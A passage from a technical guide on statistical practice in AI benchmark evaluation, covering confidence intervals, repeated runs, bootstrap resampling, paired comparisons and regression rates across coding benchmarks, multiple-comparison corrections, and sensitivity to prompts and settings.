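$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\mu_w}{R}\right)$$

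where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the $p_i$ between items, and $\mu_w$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between runs of the same item. More runs shrink only $\mu_w/R$, while more items shrink the whole expression. However many runs an evaluator adds, $\sigma_b^2/N$ remains. (With one run per item, the two components add up to $p(1-p)$, so the simple standard error already contains both.)

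Zhou and colleagues estimated both components for 16 models, with five runs on each of 99 LeetCode problems. Unlimited runs would make the interval only 14% narrower than a single run for the median model, and 23% narrower for the most variable model. Repeats changed little because the models got the same result, pass or fail, on all five runs for about 80% of the problems.

The table applies the ratio of their median model, $\mu_w/\sigma_b^2=0.34$, to a score of 57.0%, with independent tasks for simplicity:

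| Design | Interval for tasks like these | Interval for these exact tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 400 tasks, 1 run each | ± 4.9 points | ± 2.4 points |
| 400 tasks, 5 runs each | ± 4.3 points | ± 1.1 points |
| 400 tasks, unlimited runs | ± 4.2 points | 0 |
| 2,000 tasks, 1 run each | ± 2.2 points | ± 1.1 points |

Running each of 400 tasks five times takes as many runs as running 2,000 tasks once each, but the interval for generalized accuracy is about twice as wide.

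A common mistake is to treat the 2,000 runs on 400 tasks as 2,000 independent results. The simple formula then gives an interval of ± 2.2 points, which is half as wide as it should be for tasks like these and twice as wide as it should be for these exact tasks. Zhou and colleagues found the same problem in their own data, where the pooled interval was about 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for the fixed set.

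Evaluators sometimes make a related mistake by running the same items several times and reporting only how much the overall score changed. Wang points out that this leaves out the variation between items. The variation between runs is a suitable measure of uncertainty about benchmark accuracy, but not about the ability that most readers care about.

How much repeats help depends on the items. In one of Miller's examples, the probabilities $p_i$ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which gives $\sigma_b^2=1/12$ and $\mu_w=1/6$. Compared with one run per item, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half, and unlimited runs by two thirds. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature, which makes word choice less random. They expect repeats to help more on benchmarks with more medium-difficulty problems. Repeats also help more when comparing two systems on the same items, because much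 of the variation between items cancels out of the difference in scores.

Miller advises against removing the variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. If the evenly spread items are true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so every $p_i$ becomes 0 or 1. The variance between runs disappears, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The score is then exactly as uncertain as with one run at the original temperature, and more runs no longer reduce that uncertainty. Setting the temperature to zero also changes the model's behaviour and sometimes its average score.

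New items usually cost more than new runs, since someone has to write and check them. If an item costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_g$, Zhou and colleagues calculate that the best number of runs per item for a fixed budget is

$$R^*=\sqrt{\frac{\mu_w\,c_p}{\sigma_b^2\,c_g}}$$

On their benchmark, five runs would be the best choice only if a problem cost between 70 and 90 times as much as a run. They recommend two or three runs for a different reason. With only one run per problem, an evaluator can't estimate the two components separately, and without separate estimates there is no valid interval for benchmark accuracy.

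### What a statistical model adds

Keller and colleagues estimate the same components with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a kind of statistical model that is common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the probability $p_{mi}$ that model $m$ answers question $i$ correctly depends on the model's ability $a_m$ and the question's difficulty $d_i$:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=a_m-d_i$$

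The difficulties count as random draws from a bell curve, which stands for the wider population of questions.

They tried this approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). NIST's summary, *New Report*, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond. The estimated accuracies were similar across methods, but the interval widths differed. The simple standard error gave intervals that were much too wide for benchmark accuracy. Its intervals were valid for generalized accuracy, but using several trials per question made them narrower, and the mixed model made them narrower still. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether a developer may claim a lead can depend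 on which accuracy is being estimated.

The mixed model also estimates how much answers to the same question vary between attempts, which an average score hides. A set of models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, the models tended to get a given question consistently right or consistently wrong. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are logically valid, their answers to the same question varied more. More repeats would therefore improve the precision of the Formal Fallacies score more than that of the Penguins score.

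The extra precision comes from extra assumptions, for instance about the distribution of difficulties. NIST claims it only for statistical models that are "well specified", meaning that the assumptions roughly fit the data, and the method offers some ways to check this. An evaluator who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can still get a valid interval from the clustered standard error if there are enough groups.

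### Small samples

The bell curve is a poor approximation when there are few items, especially if the score is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a system passes 29 of 30 tasks. The score is 96.7%, the standard error is 3.3 points, and the interval goes from 90.2% to 103.1%, which is above the maximum possible score. If the system passes all 30, the standard error is zero and the interval goes from 100% to 100%, even though 30 passes are not enough to show that the system never fails.

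The problem comes from putting the observed score into the formula for the standard error. Wilson's interval, which dates from 1927, avoids this. It contains every possible true value $p$ that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, where the standard error is the one that $p$ itself would produce. If the true value were 83.3%, for example, the standard error for 30 tasks would be 6.8 points, and 96.7% would lie almost exactly 1.96 standard errors above it. So 83.3% is the lower limit. Solving for both limits gives

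$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}$$

with $z=1.96$. For 29 of 30, the result is about 83% to 99%. For 30 of 30, it is 88.6% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that evaluators should stop using the central limit theorem for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. Such benchmarks are increasingly common because difficult, specialised questions are expensive to write. In their simulations, they drew a true accuracy at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, and generated test results for 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. They then checked whether each type of interval contained the true accuracy. They did this for 100 true accuracies and 200 sets of results per size, or 80,000 simulated evaluations in total, and repeated the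 experiment five times.

With 100 questions, the 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Coverage was worse with fewer questions. Wilson's interval stayed close to 95% throughout. So did a Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that every accuracy is equally likely and updates it with the results. After $k$ passes in $n$ tasks, the updated distribution is

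$$\text{Beta}(1+k,\;1+n-k)$$

and the interval is its middle 95%. For 29 of 30, this gives 83.3% to 99.2%, almost the same as Wilson's. The meaning is slightly different, because a Bayesian interval contains the true accuracy with 95% probability, given the starting assumption. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary.

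They accept that the central limit theorem works well for thousands of independent questions, so they disagree with Miller mainly about small benchmarks. They would still drop it everywhere, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse for large samples, and because it is hard to know in advance whether a sample is large enough. For the 400 tasks in the constructed example, the choice makes almost no difference. Wilson's interval is 52.1% to 61.8%, and the simple one is 52.1% to 61.9%. Allowing for the 40 repositories changes the result far more, and Wilson's formula doesn't do that by itself.

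For small benchmarks with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that even Miller's clustered standard error gave intervals with too little coverage. Only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups came close to 95%. That simulation favoured the Bayesian method, because the data came from the same statistical model that the method assumes. But when they generated data that didn't match the starting assumptions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as those based on the central limit theorem.

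### The bootstrap, and what to resample

The *bootstrap* finds the interval by simulation instead of a formula. The evaluator draws 400 results from the 400 observed, with replacement, so some tasks appear several times and others not at all. The evaluator computes the new set's score, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

For a simple average of independent results, bootstrapping gives roughly the same interval as the standard error, and Miller considers it unnecessary in that case. It is useful for quantities that have no simple formula, such as METR's time horizon, which comes from a curve fitted to many tasks. METR resamples families of related tasks, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task. The intervals can be very wide. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with an interval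 from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said it meant the interval to be taken seriously.

The evaluator should resample whatever would be new in a repeat of the test. If a repeat would use other repositories, the evaluator should draw 40 repositories with replacement and keep all ten tasks from each. Drawing individual tasks would produce the narrower interval of 52% to 62% again. In *FLYAOC*, a benchmark on extracting facts about fruit-fly genes from scientific papers, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) resample the 100 genes rather than the far more numerous facts about them. *Beyond Detection* (2026), a study of models that defend people against online manipulation, resamples 20 families of scenarios and keeps every variant of each chosen family.

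A new version of a benchmark would sometimes keep the same groups of tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) distinguishes two ways of resampling SWE-bench. If a new version would contain different tasks from the same repositories in the same proportions, the evaluator should resample tasks within each repository. Resampling whole repositories instead accounts for features that all the tasks in a repository share. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, deliberately picked the 15 mobile apps in their benchmark, so they treat the apps as fixed and resample only the scenarios and the levels below them. Their interval therefore covers new scenarios in those 15 apps, but not new apps.

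The bootstrap doesn't solve the problem of small samples. If a system passes 30 of 30 tasks, every resampled set also has 30 passes, so the interval has zero width. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals had poor coverage in their simulations, and Arawjo warns against using them for evaluations with fewer than 100 items.

It also fails when there are few groups, however many items they contain. Qiu drew sets of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and resampled whole repositories. Coverage was 91% when the tasks came from eight repositories, 82% with four, 53% with two and zero with one, because resampling a single repository always gives the same tasks. *SOTA or Luck?* therefore treats resampling SWE-bench Verified's 12 repositories as a stress test, not as a calibrated interval.

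Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from earlier results on the same benchmark and multiplying the width of the simple interval by the square root of the design effect. With data from ten earlier submissions, this brought coverage to between 94% and 95%, even for tasks from a single repository. The correlation differs between systems, though, so a correction that is right for a typical submission may be inaccurate for an unusual one. The correction also worked less well for pass@16, which counts an item as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On GSM-Symbolic, coverage for pass@16 was only 76% with ten templates.

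The same score can have several valid intervals, so the evaluator should state what the reported interval covers. A full statement for the constructed example would be "57.0%, with a 95% interval of 50% to 64% for similar tasks from other repositories, based on one run on each of 400 tasks from 40 repositories."

### Errors that no sampling interval covers

All of these intervals describe how a score would vary with other items or other runs. They do not include errors that would be the same in every repeat, and collecting more data does not reduce those errors. Suppose the system in the constructed example really solves 60% of such tasks, but faulty tests reject one in twenty correct solutions. The expected score is then 57%. With 400 tasks, the interval of 52% to 62% happens to contain the true 60%. With 40,000 independent tasks and the same score, the interval would narrow to 56.5% to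 57.5% and exclude the true value.

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their study. LeetCode's hidden tests may accept some wrong programs, but the study's formula has no term for such errors, and the researchers had no additional tests to estimate how common they are. A biased judge causes the same problem, and Arawjo shows that such a judge can produce false findings even if it agrees well with human graders.

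*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes the random parts of an evaluation from the fixed ones. Averaging over more items or repetitions reduces the random variation but not the effect of a fixed choice such as the scoring method, so evaluators should report separately how much the score changes when they change that choice.

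The interval around 57.0% is based on counting the 20 empty runs as failures, so the missing results need separate treatment. If all 20 had passed, the score would be 62.0%, with a simple interval of 57.2% to 66.8%. To allow for both the missing results and the choice of tasks, the evaluator could report a range from 52.1%, the lower limit of the first interval, to 66.8%, the upper limit of the second. This range still assumes that the tasks are independent.

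A broken extraction rule can make an interval look precise. Gemma-4 scored 0.2% on a CTI-Bench task where the script could read almost none of its answers. Wilson's interval for that score runs from about 0.1% to 0.7%, but the model scored 70.9% under the standardised pipeline.

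## Compare two versions, and count what got worse

Suppose the developer of the system in the constructed example releases a new version, and the evaluator runs it on the same 400 tasks. It passes 240 where the old version passed 228, so the score rises from 57.0% to 60.0%. The new version might have solved everything the old one did and 12 tasks more, but the results for each task show a different picture:

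| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passed | 204 | 24 |
| Old version failed | 36 | 136 |

The new version solves 36 tasks that the old version failed, and fails 24 that the old version solved. Each of those 24 failures is a *regression*. A team that depended on those 24 tasks will find the new version worse, even though its score is higher.

### Why to compare item by item

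One way to get an interval for the 3.0-point gain is to treat the two scores as independent samples and add their variances:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.57\times0.43}{400}+\frac{0.60\times0.40}{400}}=0.0348$$

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 6.8 points either way, so the interval runs from −3.8 to +9.8.

This interval is too wide because both versions attempted the same tasks. If the 400 tasks happen to be easy, both scores come out too high, and most of the error disappears when the evaluator subtracts one from the other. To take account of this, the evaluator gives each task a difference of +1 if the new version gained it, −1 if it lost it, and 0 if nothing changed. With $G$ gains and $L$ losses in $n$ tasks, the average difference is $(G-L)/n$ and its standard error is

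$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{G+L-\frac{(G-L)^2}{n}}$$

For 36 gains and 24 losses, the standard error is 1.93 points, so the paired interval is 3.0 ± 3.8 points, or −0.8 to +6.8. It needs no extra data and is just over half as wide as the first interval, but it still includes zero. If the tasks come in groups, such as code repositories, the evaluator can put the task differences into the clustered formula from the previous section.

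McNemar's test, a standard method, uses only the 60 tasks whose outcome changed. If the two versions were equally good overall, each change would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. Sixty fair coin tosses split 36 to 24 or more unevenly about 15.5% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of an improvement.

Pairing helps only if the two systems tend to pass the same items. *TensorBench* (Yan and Kjolstad, 2026) tested coding agents on 199 tasks that extend a software framework for numerical computing. The two best agents, which used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, passed 78 tasks in common and failed 31 in common. Claude alone passed 51, and GPT-5.5 alone passed 39. Claude's lead is also 12 tasks, or 6.0 points, but it comes from 90 differing outcomes instead of 60. The margin of error is 9.3 points with pairing and 9.5 without, so pairing makes almost no difference. Cohen's kappa, which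 measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, is only 0.05 for these two agents. Someone who switched from GPT-5.5 to the higher-scoring Claude would have lost 39 of the 117 tasks GPT-5.5 had solved.

### One count of losses, three rates

The 24 losses in the constructed example can produce three different regression rates:

| Calculation | Rate | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 24/400 | 6.0% | What share of all tasks stopped working? |
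| 24/228 | 10.5% | How likely is a task that used to work to fail now? |
| 24/60 | 40% | What share of the changes were for the worse? |

Subtracting the first rate from the rate of gains gives the change in score, which is 9.0% minus 6.0%, or 3.0 points. The second rate is the most useful for existing users, who mostly rely on tasks that the old version could do. The third shows the balance between gains and losses, and would be about 50% for two equally good versions. It doesn't measure how much changed, since two losses among five changes would also give 40%.

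Machine learning researchers call the first rate the *negative flip rate*. Sijie Yan, Yuanjun Xiong and colleagues introduced the term for image classifiers in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). A negative flip is an image that the old classifier labelled correctly and the new one gets wrong. The rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of test images.

Under this definition, the negative flip rate tends to be higher when the old version passed more tasks. If an update breaks 10.5% of the tasks that passed before, an old version that passed 360 of the 400 tasks would lose about 38 of them, for a negative flip rate of 9.5%. One that passed 40 would lose about four, for a rate of 1%. Dividing by the number of tasks that passed before, rather than by all 400, removes this effect. The rate can still be lower for a weak old version, because it tends to pass only easy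 tasks, which its successor is less likely to fail.

The choice of denominator can also change which system looks safer. In TensorBench, 32 of Claude Opus 4.7's 199 patches (sets of code changes) broke a test that had passed before (16.1%), compared with 56 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 199 (28.1%). A patch that breaks a test fails its task, so the rate can also be calculated over failed tasks only. It is then 32 of 70 (45.7%) for Claude and 56 of 127 (44.1%) for GPT-5.3-Codex. Claude broke tests less often overall, but a slightly larger share of its failures included a broken test.

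### Losses that come from chance

An evaluator who ran the old version twice would also find tasks that passed the first time and failed the second. If the system passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$, this happens with probability $p_i(1-p_i)$. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over all tasks is the variance between runs, which Zhou and colleagues estimated on programming problems. With the ratio they found for their median model, a system scoring 57.0% would show about 25 losses and about 25 gains in 400 tasks without any update. The 24 losses in the constructed example could therefore all be due to chance.

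One extra run of the old version shows how many losses to expect without an update. Running both versions several times on each task is better, because the evaluator can see which tasks went from passing reliably to failing reliably. It also narrows the interval for the difference. With the same ratio for both versions, five runs per task would cut the paired margin from 3.8 points to about 2.2.

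Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, builds this kind of variation into the definition of a regression. The success rate has regressed if it fell by more than a margin $\delta$ that the tester chose in advance:

$$p_{\text{new}}<p_{\text{old}}-\delta$$

A test can end in a pass, a fail or an "inconclusive" verdict, which means there were too few runs to decide. The inconclusive verdict keeps a team from treating a lack of evidence as proof that nothing got worse. In the constructed example, the paired interval starts at −0.8, so with a margin of 3 points the evaluator could rule out a regression in the overall score, though not show an improvement. Many individual tasks could still have got worse, because an equal number of gains would keep the average stable.

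### What coding benchmarks count as a regression

The comparisons so far were between versions of an agent on the same tasks. Several coding benchmarks instead use "regression" to mean that an agent's edits broke software that worked before. These benchmarks usually measure regressions by individual tests within a task, but they count broken tests in different ways.

TensorBench reports the percentage of all 199 patches that break at least one existing test. A patch that breaks one test counts the same as one that breaks fifty. The results range from 16.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 45.2% for the open model Qwen3-Coder. This rate can rise even when the pass rate improves. From GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.4, the share of solved tasks rose from 36.2% to 38.7%, and the share of patches that broke something rose from 28.1% to 36.7%.

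Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, study maintenance over many rounds. Each of their 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real code repository and aims for the behaviour of a later one, on average 233 days further on. In each round, one agent reads the failing tests and writes up to five requirements, and a second agent changes the code. There are at most 20 rounds. The benchmark's main measure starts from the *normalized change*. It compares the number of tests that the current code passes, $P_{\text{now}}$, with the numbers for the starting code and the target:

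$$a=\frac{P_{\text{now}}-P_{\text{start}}}{P_{\text{target}}-P_{\text{start}}}\ \text{ for a net gain},\qquad a=\frac{P_{\text{now}}-P_{\text{start}}}{P_{\text{start}}}\ \text{ for a net loss}$$

The value is 1 when the agent reaches the target and −1 when it has broken every test that passed at the start. Gains are divided by the gap between the start and the target, while losses are divided by the number of tests that passed at the start. Suppose the starting code passes 100 tests and the target passes 150. Ten more passing tests give 10/50 = +0.20, but ten fewer give −10/100 = −0.10. The value reflects only the net change, so an agent that fixes 30 tests and breaks 20 gets the same +0.20 as an agent that fixes ten and breaks none.

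The benchmark's headline score, EvoScore, is a weighted average of the normalized changes $a_1,\dots,a_N$ after each of the $N$ rounds:

$$\text{EvoScore}=\frac{\gamma a_1+\gamma^2 a_2+\dots+\gamma^N a_N}{\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots+\gamma^N}$$

With $\gamma=1$ every round counts equally, and a larger $\gamma$ gives later rounds more weight. As $\gamma$ increased, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen moved up in the ranking, while those from MiniMax, GPT and DeepSeek moved down.

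Because a net measure can hide regressions, Chen and colleagues also report the *zero-regression rate*, the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a passing test in any round. It was below 0.25 for most of the 20 models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. The length of the runs matters here, as it does for harmful steps. If each round had an independent 7% chance of a regression, only about 23% of 20-round tasks would have none. Stronger models also tend to finish in fewer rounds, so they have fewer chances to break a test.

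FeatureArc, a benchmark from Tencent, extends one software feature in two to ten stages, with each stage building on the agent's own earlier code. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FEATUREARC*, ran ten agents on 73 such tasks and report three rates:

- In 11.1% of all runs, the final code failed the tests of behaviour that had existed before the feature.
- Among runs whose complete new feature worked at the end, 3.3% failed those tests. This is the *pure regression rate*.
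- Among runs that passed the new-behaviour tests at every stage, 7.3% failed the tests of the complete feature at the end. This is the *in-chain regression rate*, and it concerns the feature itself.

The first two rates differ mostly because the lower one counts only runs in which the new feature worked. The published percentages imply that about 80 of the 730 runs damaged existing behaviour, and that the new feature worked in only about seven of those. The lower rate applies to someone who accepts only working features, and the higher one to someone who lets an agent edit a live codebase without checking. Wang and colleagues point out that the rate over all runs measures something broader than the pure regression rate.

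These rates exclude features that never worked, which caused far more trouble in this benchmark than regressions did. Agents passed the new-behaviour tests in 70.2% of stages that followed a successful stage but only 22.6% of those that followed a failed one. Software with a low regression rate can therefore still be unreliable.

LoopsBench reports a count per run instead of a percentage. Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *LOOPSBENCH*, split 112 long programming tasks into units that depend on one another. Once an agent has completed a unit, the unit's tests stay in force for the rest of the run. The study compares four ways of keeping an agent working over a long period:

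| Method | Regression events per run | Tasks resolved | Rounds per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code goal mode | 0.13 | 17.65% | 34.69 |
| Ralph loop | 0.17 | 7.84% | 13.24 |
| Codex goal mode | 0.34 | 20.59% | 32.76 |
| Claude dynamic workflows | 0.36 | 24.11% | 97.96 |

The dynamic workflows have the most regressions per run, but they also resolve the most tasks and run for by far the most rounds. A round here is a stretch of work within one context, the text that the model can see at a time. Per 100 rounds, the dynamic workflows have about 0.4 regressions, compared with about 1.3 for the Ralph loop. Rounds are only a rough measure of the amount of work, but dividing by them reverses the order of these two methods.

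In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found a regression rate of 7.11% for Claude Code and 0.24% for mini-swe-agent, a much simpler tool. They attribute the simpler tools' low rates to the fact that those tools had completed few units that could regress. An agent that achieves little also makes fewer later edits that could break its earlier work.

The next table shows how far the definitions differ:

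| Benchmark | What it counts | What it divides by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | Tasks without a broken test in any round | All tasks | Below 0.25 for most models |
| TensorBench | Patches that break at least one existing test | All patches | 16.1% to 45.2% |
| FeatureArc (pure regression) | Runs that fail tests of existing behaviour | Runs whose new feature works | 3.3% |
| LoopsBench | Regression events | Runs | 0.13 to 0.36 |

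FeatureArc's 3.3% and TensorBench's 16.1% don't show that agents are five times safer on FeatureArc's tasks, because the two benchmarks define the rate differently. Suppose an agent breaks existing tests in 20 of 100 runs, with 30 separate breakages in total. The new feature works in 50 runs, including 2 of those 20. The agent's rate is 20/100 = 20% by TensorBench's definition and 2/50 = 4% by FeatureArc's. The same runs give 0.30 events per run in the style of LoopsBench, and a zero-regression rate of 0.80. The benchmarks also use different tasks, tests and run lengths, so their results would not be comparable even with the same denominator.

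### Many comparisons at once

Comparing more systems produces more false findings. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (Pall, 2026) tested twelve models, which form 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs, on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. If all twelve were equally good and the evaluator tested each pair at the usual 5% level, about three pairs would look different by chance.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 66 tests, a difference counts only if chance would produce one at least as large less than 0.076% of the time, which means it has to be about 3.4 standard errors instead of 1.96. Holm's method gives the same protection but finds more real differences. It applies the strictest threshold to the clearest difference and a slightly looser one to each difference after that, stopping at the first that fails.

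Pall also had one person without specialist training answer 60 of the harder questions, and compared that person with each of the twelve models. None of the differences was significant after correction for twelve tests. This can't show that the person and the models were equally good, because with only 60 questions the person's score of 80.0% has an interval from 68.2% to 88.2%.

A benchmark can be less informative than its number of questions suggests. All twelve models had the same result on 148 of the 406 questions, so those questions show no gains or losses between any two models. They still belong in the denominator, because removing them would exaggerate every difference. The questions also come from only 34 documents, one of which supplied 63 of them, so a confidence interval for the paired difference has to account for the grouping of questions by document.

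If a developer tries ten prompts and reports only the one that beat the old version, the result needs a correction because it is the best of ten comparisons, even though readers see only one. A single comparison that the evaluator planned from the start needs no correction.

### The smallest difference a test can detect

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can estimate how large a difference would have to be for the test to find it. The usual target is an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors. (This is 1.96 for the significance threshold plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) If $\psi$ is the share of items on which the two systems' results differ, the smallest detectable difference is approximately

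$$\delta_{\min}\approx2.8\sqrt{\frac{\psi}{n}}$$

In the constructed example, $\psi$ is 60/400 = 15%. The two best agents in TensorBench differed on 45% of tasks. The table gives the smallest detectable difference in percentage points, for independent items with one run each:

| Items | 10% of results differ | 15% differ | 45% differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 13.3 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 9.4 |
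| 1,600 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 4.7 |

With 400 tasks, the evaluator in the constructed example could reliably detect only differences of about 5.4 points or more. Detecting a true gain of 3.0 points would take about 1,300 tasks. The evaluator should estimate $\psi$ from an earlier pair of versions or a small pilot, because the comparison's own results come too late for planning.

The same calculation applies to repeated runs of a single task. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. At $5 to $15 per run, one check of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, analyzing results as they came in and stopping once the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. The number of runs needed also depends on the starting success rate. About 100 runs are enough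 to detect a fall from a known 90% to 80%, but a fall from a known 50% to 40% takes about 210. If the 50% is itself an estimate, each version needs about 420 runs.

### Claims to be the best

Developers often describe the model with the highest average score as "state of the art". Oh (2026), in *Position*, argues that this phrase promises more than an average can support, because readers also expect the lead to be large, consistent and stable. Oh tests these expectations with the differences between two models on each dataset or subject area in a benchmark:

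- *Effect size* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. It should exceed 0.2.
- *Win rate* is the share of datasets on which the leader does better. It should exceed 60%.
- *Breakdown point* is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would cost the leader its lead. It should exceed 20%.

Suppose model A beats model B by 12 points on one dataset and loses by one point on each of nine others. A leads by 0.3 points on average but fails all three tests. Its effect size is 0.07, its win rate is 10%, and removing the one dataset it wins puts B ahead.

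Oh compared the top 20 models on each of ten public leaderboards, covering language, images, audio and other fields. In more than half of the comparisons, the leader failed at least one test. On MMLU, a language model benchmark with 57 subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, the ones most likely to attract such claims. Using fewer subjects hardly changed the failure rate. Oh concludes that the failures occur because the differences between models vary so much from subject to subject, and that adding similar subjects would not solve this.

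The thresholds for effect size and win rate are fairly lenient. With 57 subjects, an effect size of 0.2 corresponds to a lead of only about 1.5 standard errors. The breakdown point is more demanding because it removes the datasets on which the leader did best, which eliminates almost any small lead. A lead can fail a test and still be real. A model that is much better at mathematics and slightly worse at everything else may really have the highest average, and a buyer who needs mathematics should choose it. Oh accepts this and doesn't propose the tests as requirements. Oh recommends describing such a model as having the highest average score, and keeping broader claims of superiority for leads that pass all three tests.

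## Test how far the score depends on the settings

The paired comparison of two versions also works for one version under two settings. If the evaluator in the constructed example rewords the prompt and runs the same 400 tasks again, some tasks will go from pass to fail and others from fail to pass, even though the system hasn't changed. A reader who sees only "57.0%" can't tell whether another reasonable set-up would have given 55% or 75%. In a *sensitivity analysis*, the evaluator repeats the evaluation under several reasonable set-ups and reports how much the score changes.

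### The operating regime

The *operating regime* is the set of conditions under which a system runs during an evaluation. A full record covers at least these parameters:

| Parameter | What to record |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | The full text, including any system message and worked examples |
| Sampling | Temperature, and any limit on which words the software may pick |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and the number of tokens it allows if the developer publishes it |
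| Token and time budgets | The limits per response and per run |
| Tools | What the system can use, such as web search or code execution |
| Harness | Its name and version, and what it keeps in the model's context |
| Attempts | The number per item, and whether the score uses their average or the best one |
| Thresholds | Any cut-off that turns a rating into a decision |
| Access | The company whose servers run the model, and the interface |

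When a system returns a rating instead of a yes or no, its benchmark score can depend on the cut-off. Suppose a filter rates each message from 0 to 1 and blocks everything above 0.5. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 would catch more harmful messages but also block more harmless ones, so the filter's catch rate means little unless the evaluator states the cut-off.

Even simple benchmarks can be run with different settings. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of 198 multiple-choice science questions, and an evaluator only has to put each question in a prompt. Epoch AI compared four popular software libraries that do this. Each uses a different prompt, and only two include an instruction to think step by step. The default temperature is 0 in one library, 0.5 in two and 1.0 in the fourth.

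The settings an evaluator requests may also differ from the settings the model runs with. When Epoch AI called the open model gpt-oss through an intermediary, one hosting company never received the reasoning effort setting, so the low, medium and high levels all performed the same. Other companies cut responses off below the length limit they advertised. Logging the number of tokens in each response helps catch both problems.

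### Vary one setting at a time

The evaluator should choose a *reference setting* before seeing any results and use its score as the headline figure. Good candidates are the set-up the benchmark's developers documented and the one most users will have. The evaluator should also list in advance the alternatives to test, and say why someone might prefer each one.

Testing every combination of settings is rarely practical. Nine parameters with three values each give 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations, whereas changing one parameter at a time from the reference setting takes 1 + 9 × 2 = 19 evaluations. All 19 should use the same items, and the evaluator should also run the reference setting a second time to see how many results differ by chance.

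For the constructed example, part of the outcome might look like this:

| Setting | Score | Gains | Losses | Difference from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 57.0% | – | – | – |
| Reference, repeated | 57.5% | 26 | 24 | +0.5 ± 3.5 points |
| Reworded prompt | 56.0% | 25 | 29 | −1.0 ± 3.6 points |
| Double token budget | 63.0% | 38 | 14 | +6.0 ± 3.5 points |

Rewording the prompt changed 54 results and repeating the run without changes changed 50, so there is no sign that the wording matters. The token budget does matter. The evaluator could report "57.0% at the reference setting, and 56.0% to 63.0% across the settings tested". This range depends on which settings the evaluator tried, and trying more can widen it but not narrow it, so it isn't a confidence interval.

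If the evaluation compares several systems, the evaluator should test each one under every setting, because a setting may help some systems more than others. The evaluator should then report each system's range of scores and whether the ranking changed. The ranges alone don't show whether the ranking changed, because a two-point change can reverse the order of two systems with close scores, while a ten-point change in every score can leave the order the same.

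One-at-a-time tests miss *interactions*, where the effect of one parameter depends on another. Suppose that the evaluator also raises the reasoning effort:

| | Normal token budget | Double token budget |
|---|---|---|
| Normal effort | 57.0% | 63.0% |
| High effort | 53.0% | 72.0% |

On its own, higher effort costs 4 points and a double budget gains 6, so changing both should give 59.0% if the effects simply add up. The actual score is 72.0%. Higher effort makes the system write more before it answers, and under the normal budget it often runs out of tokens. The interaction is the difference between the actual score and the sum of the separate effects:

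$$72.0-63.0-53.0+57.0=13.0\text{ points}$$

Evaluators can't test every pair of parameters, but they can test pairs that are likely to interact, such as effort and token budget, prompt format and extraction rule, or model and harness. For example, in one AthenaBench task in the cybersecurity audit, models list the attack techniques that a report describes, and the extraction rule reads only the last line of the response. A prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning can lead a model to name the right techniques in its reasoning but leave them out of the last line. Berriche and colleagues compared this kind of prompt with a plain one and one that included worked examples. The choice of prompt changed a model's score by up to 40 points, with a median of 7.

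### Choosing the best setting afterwards

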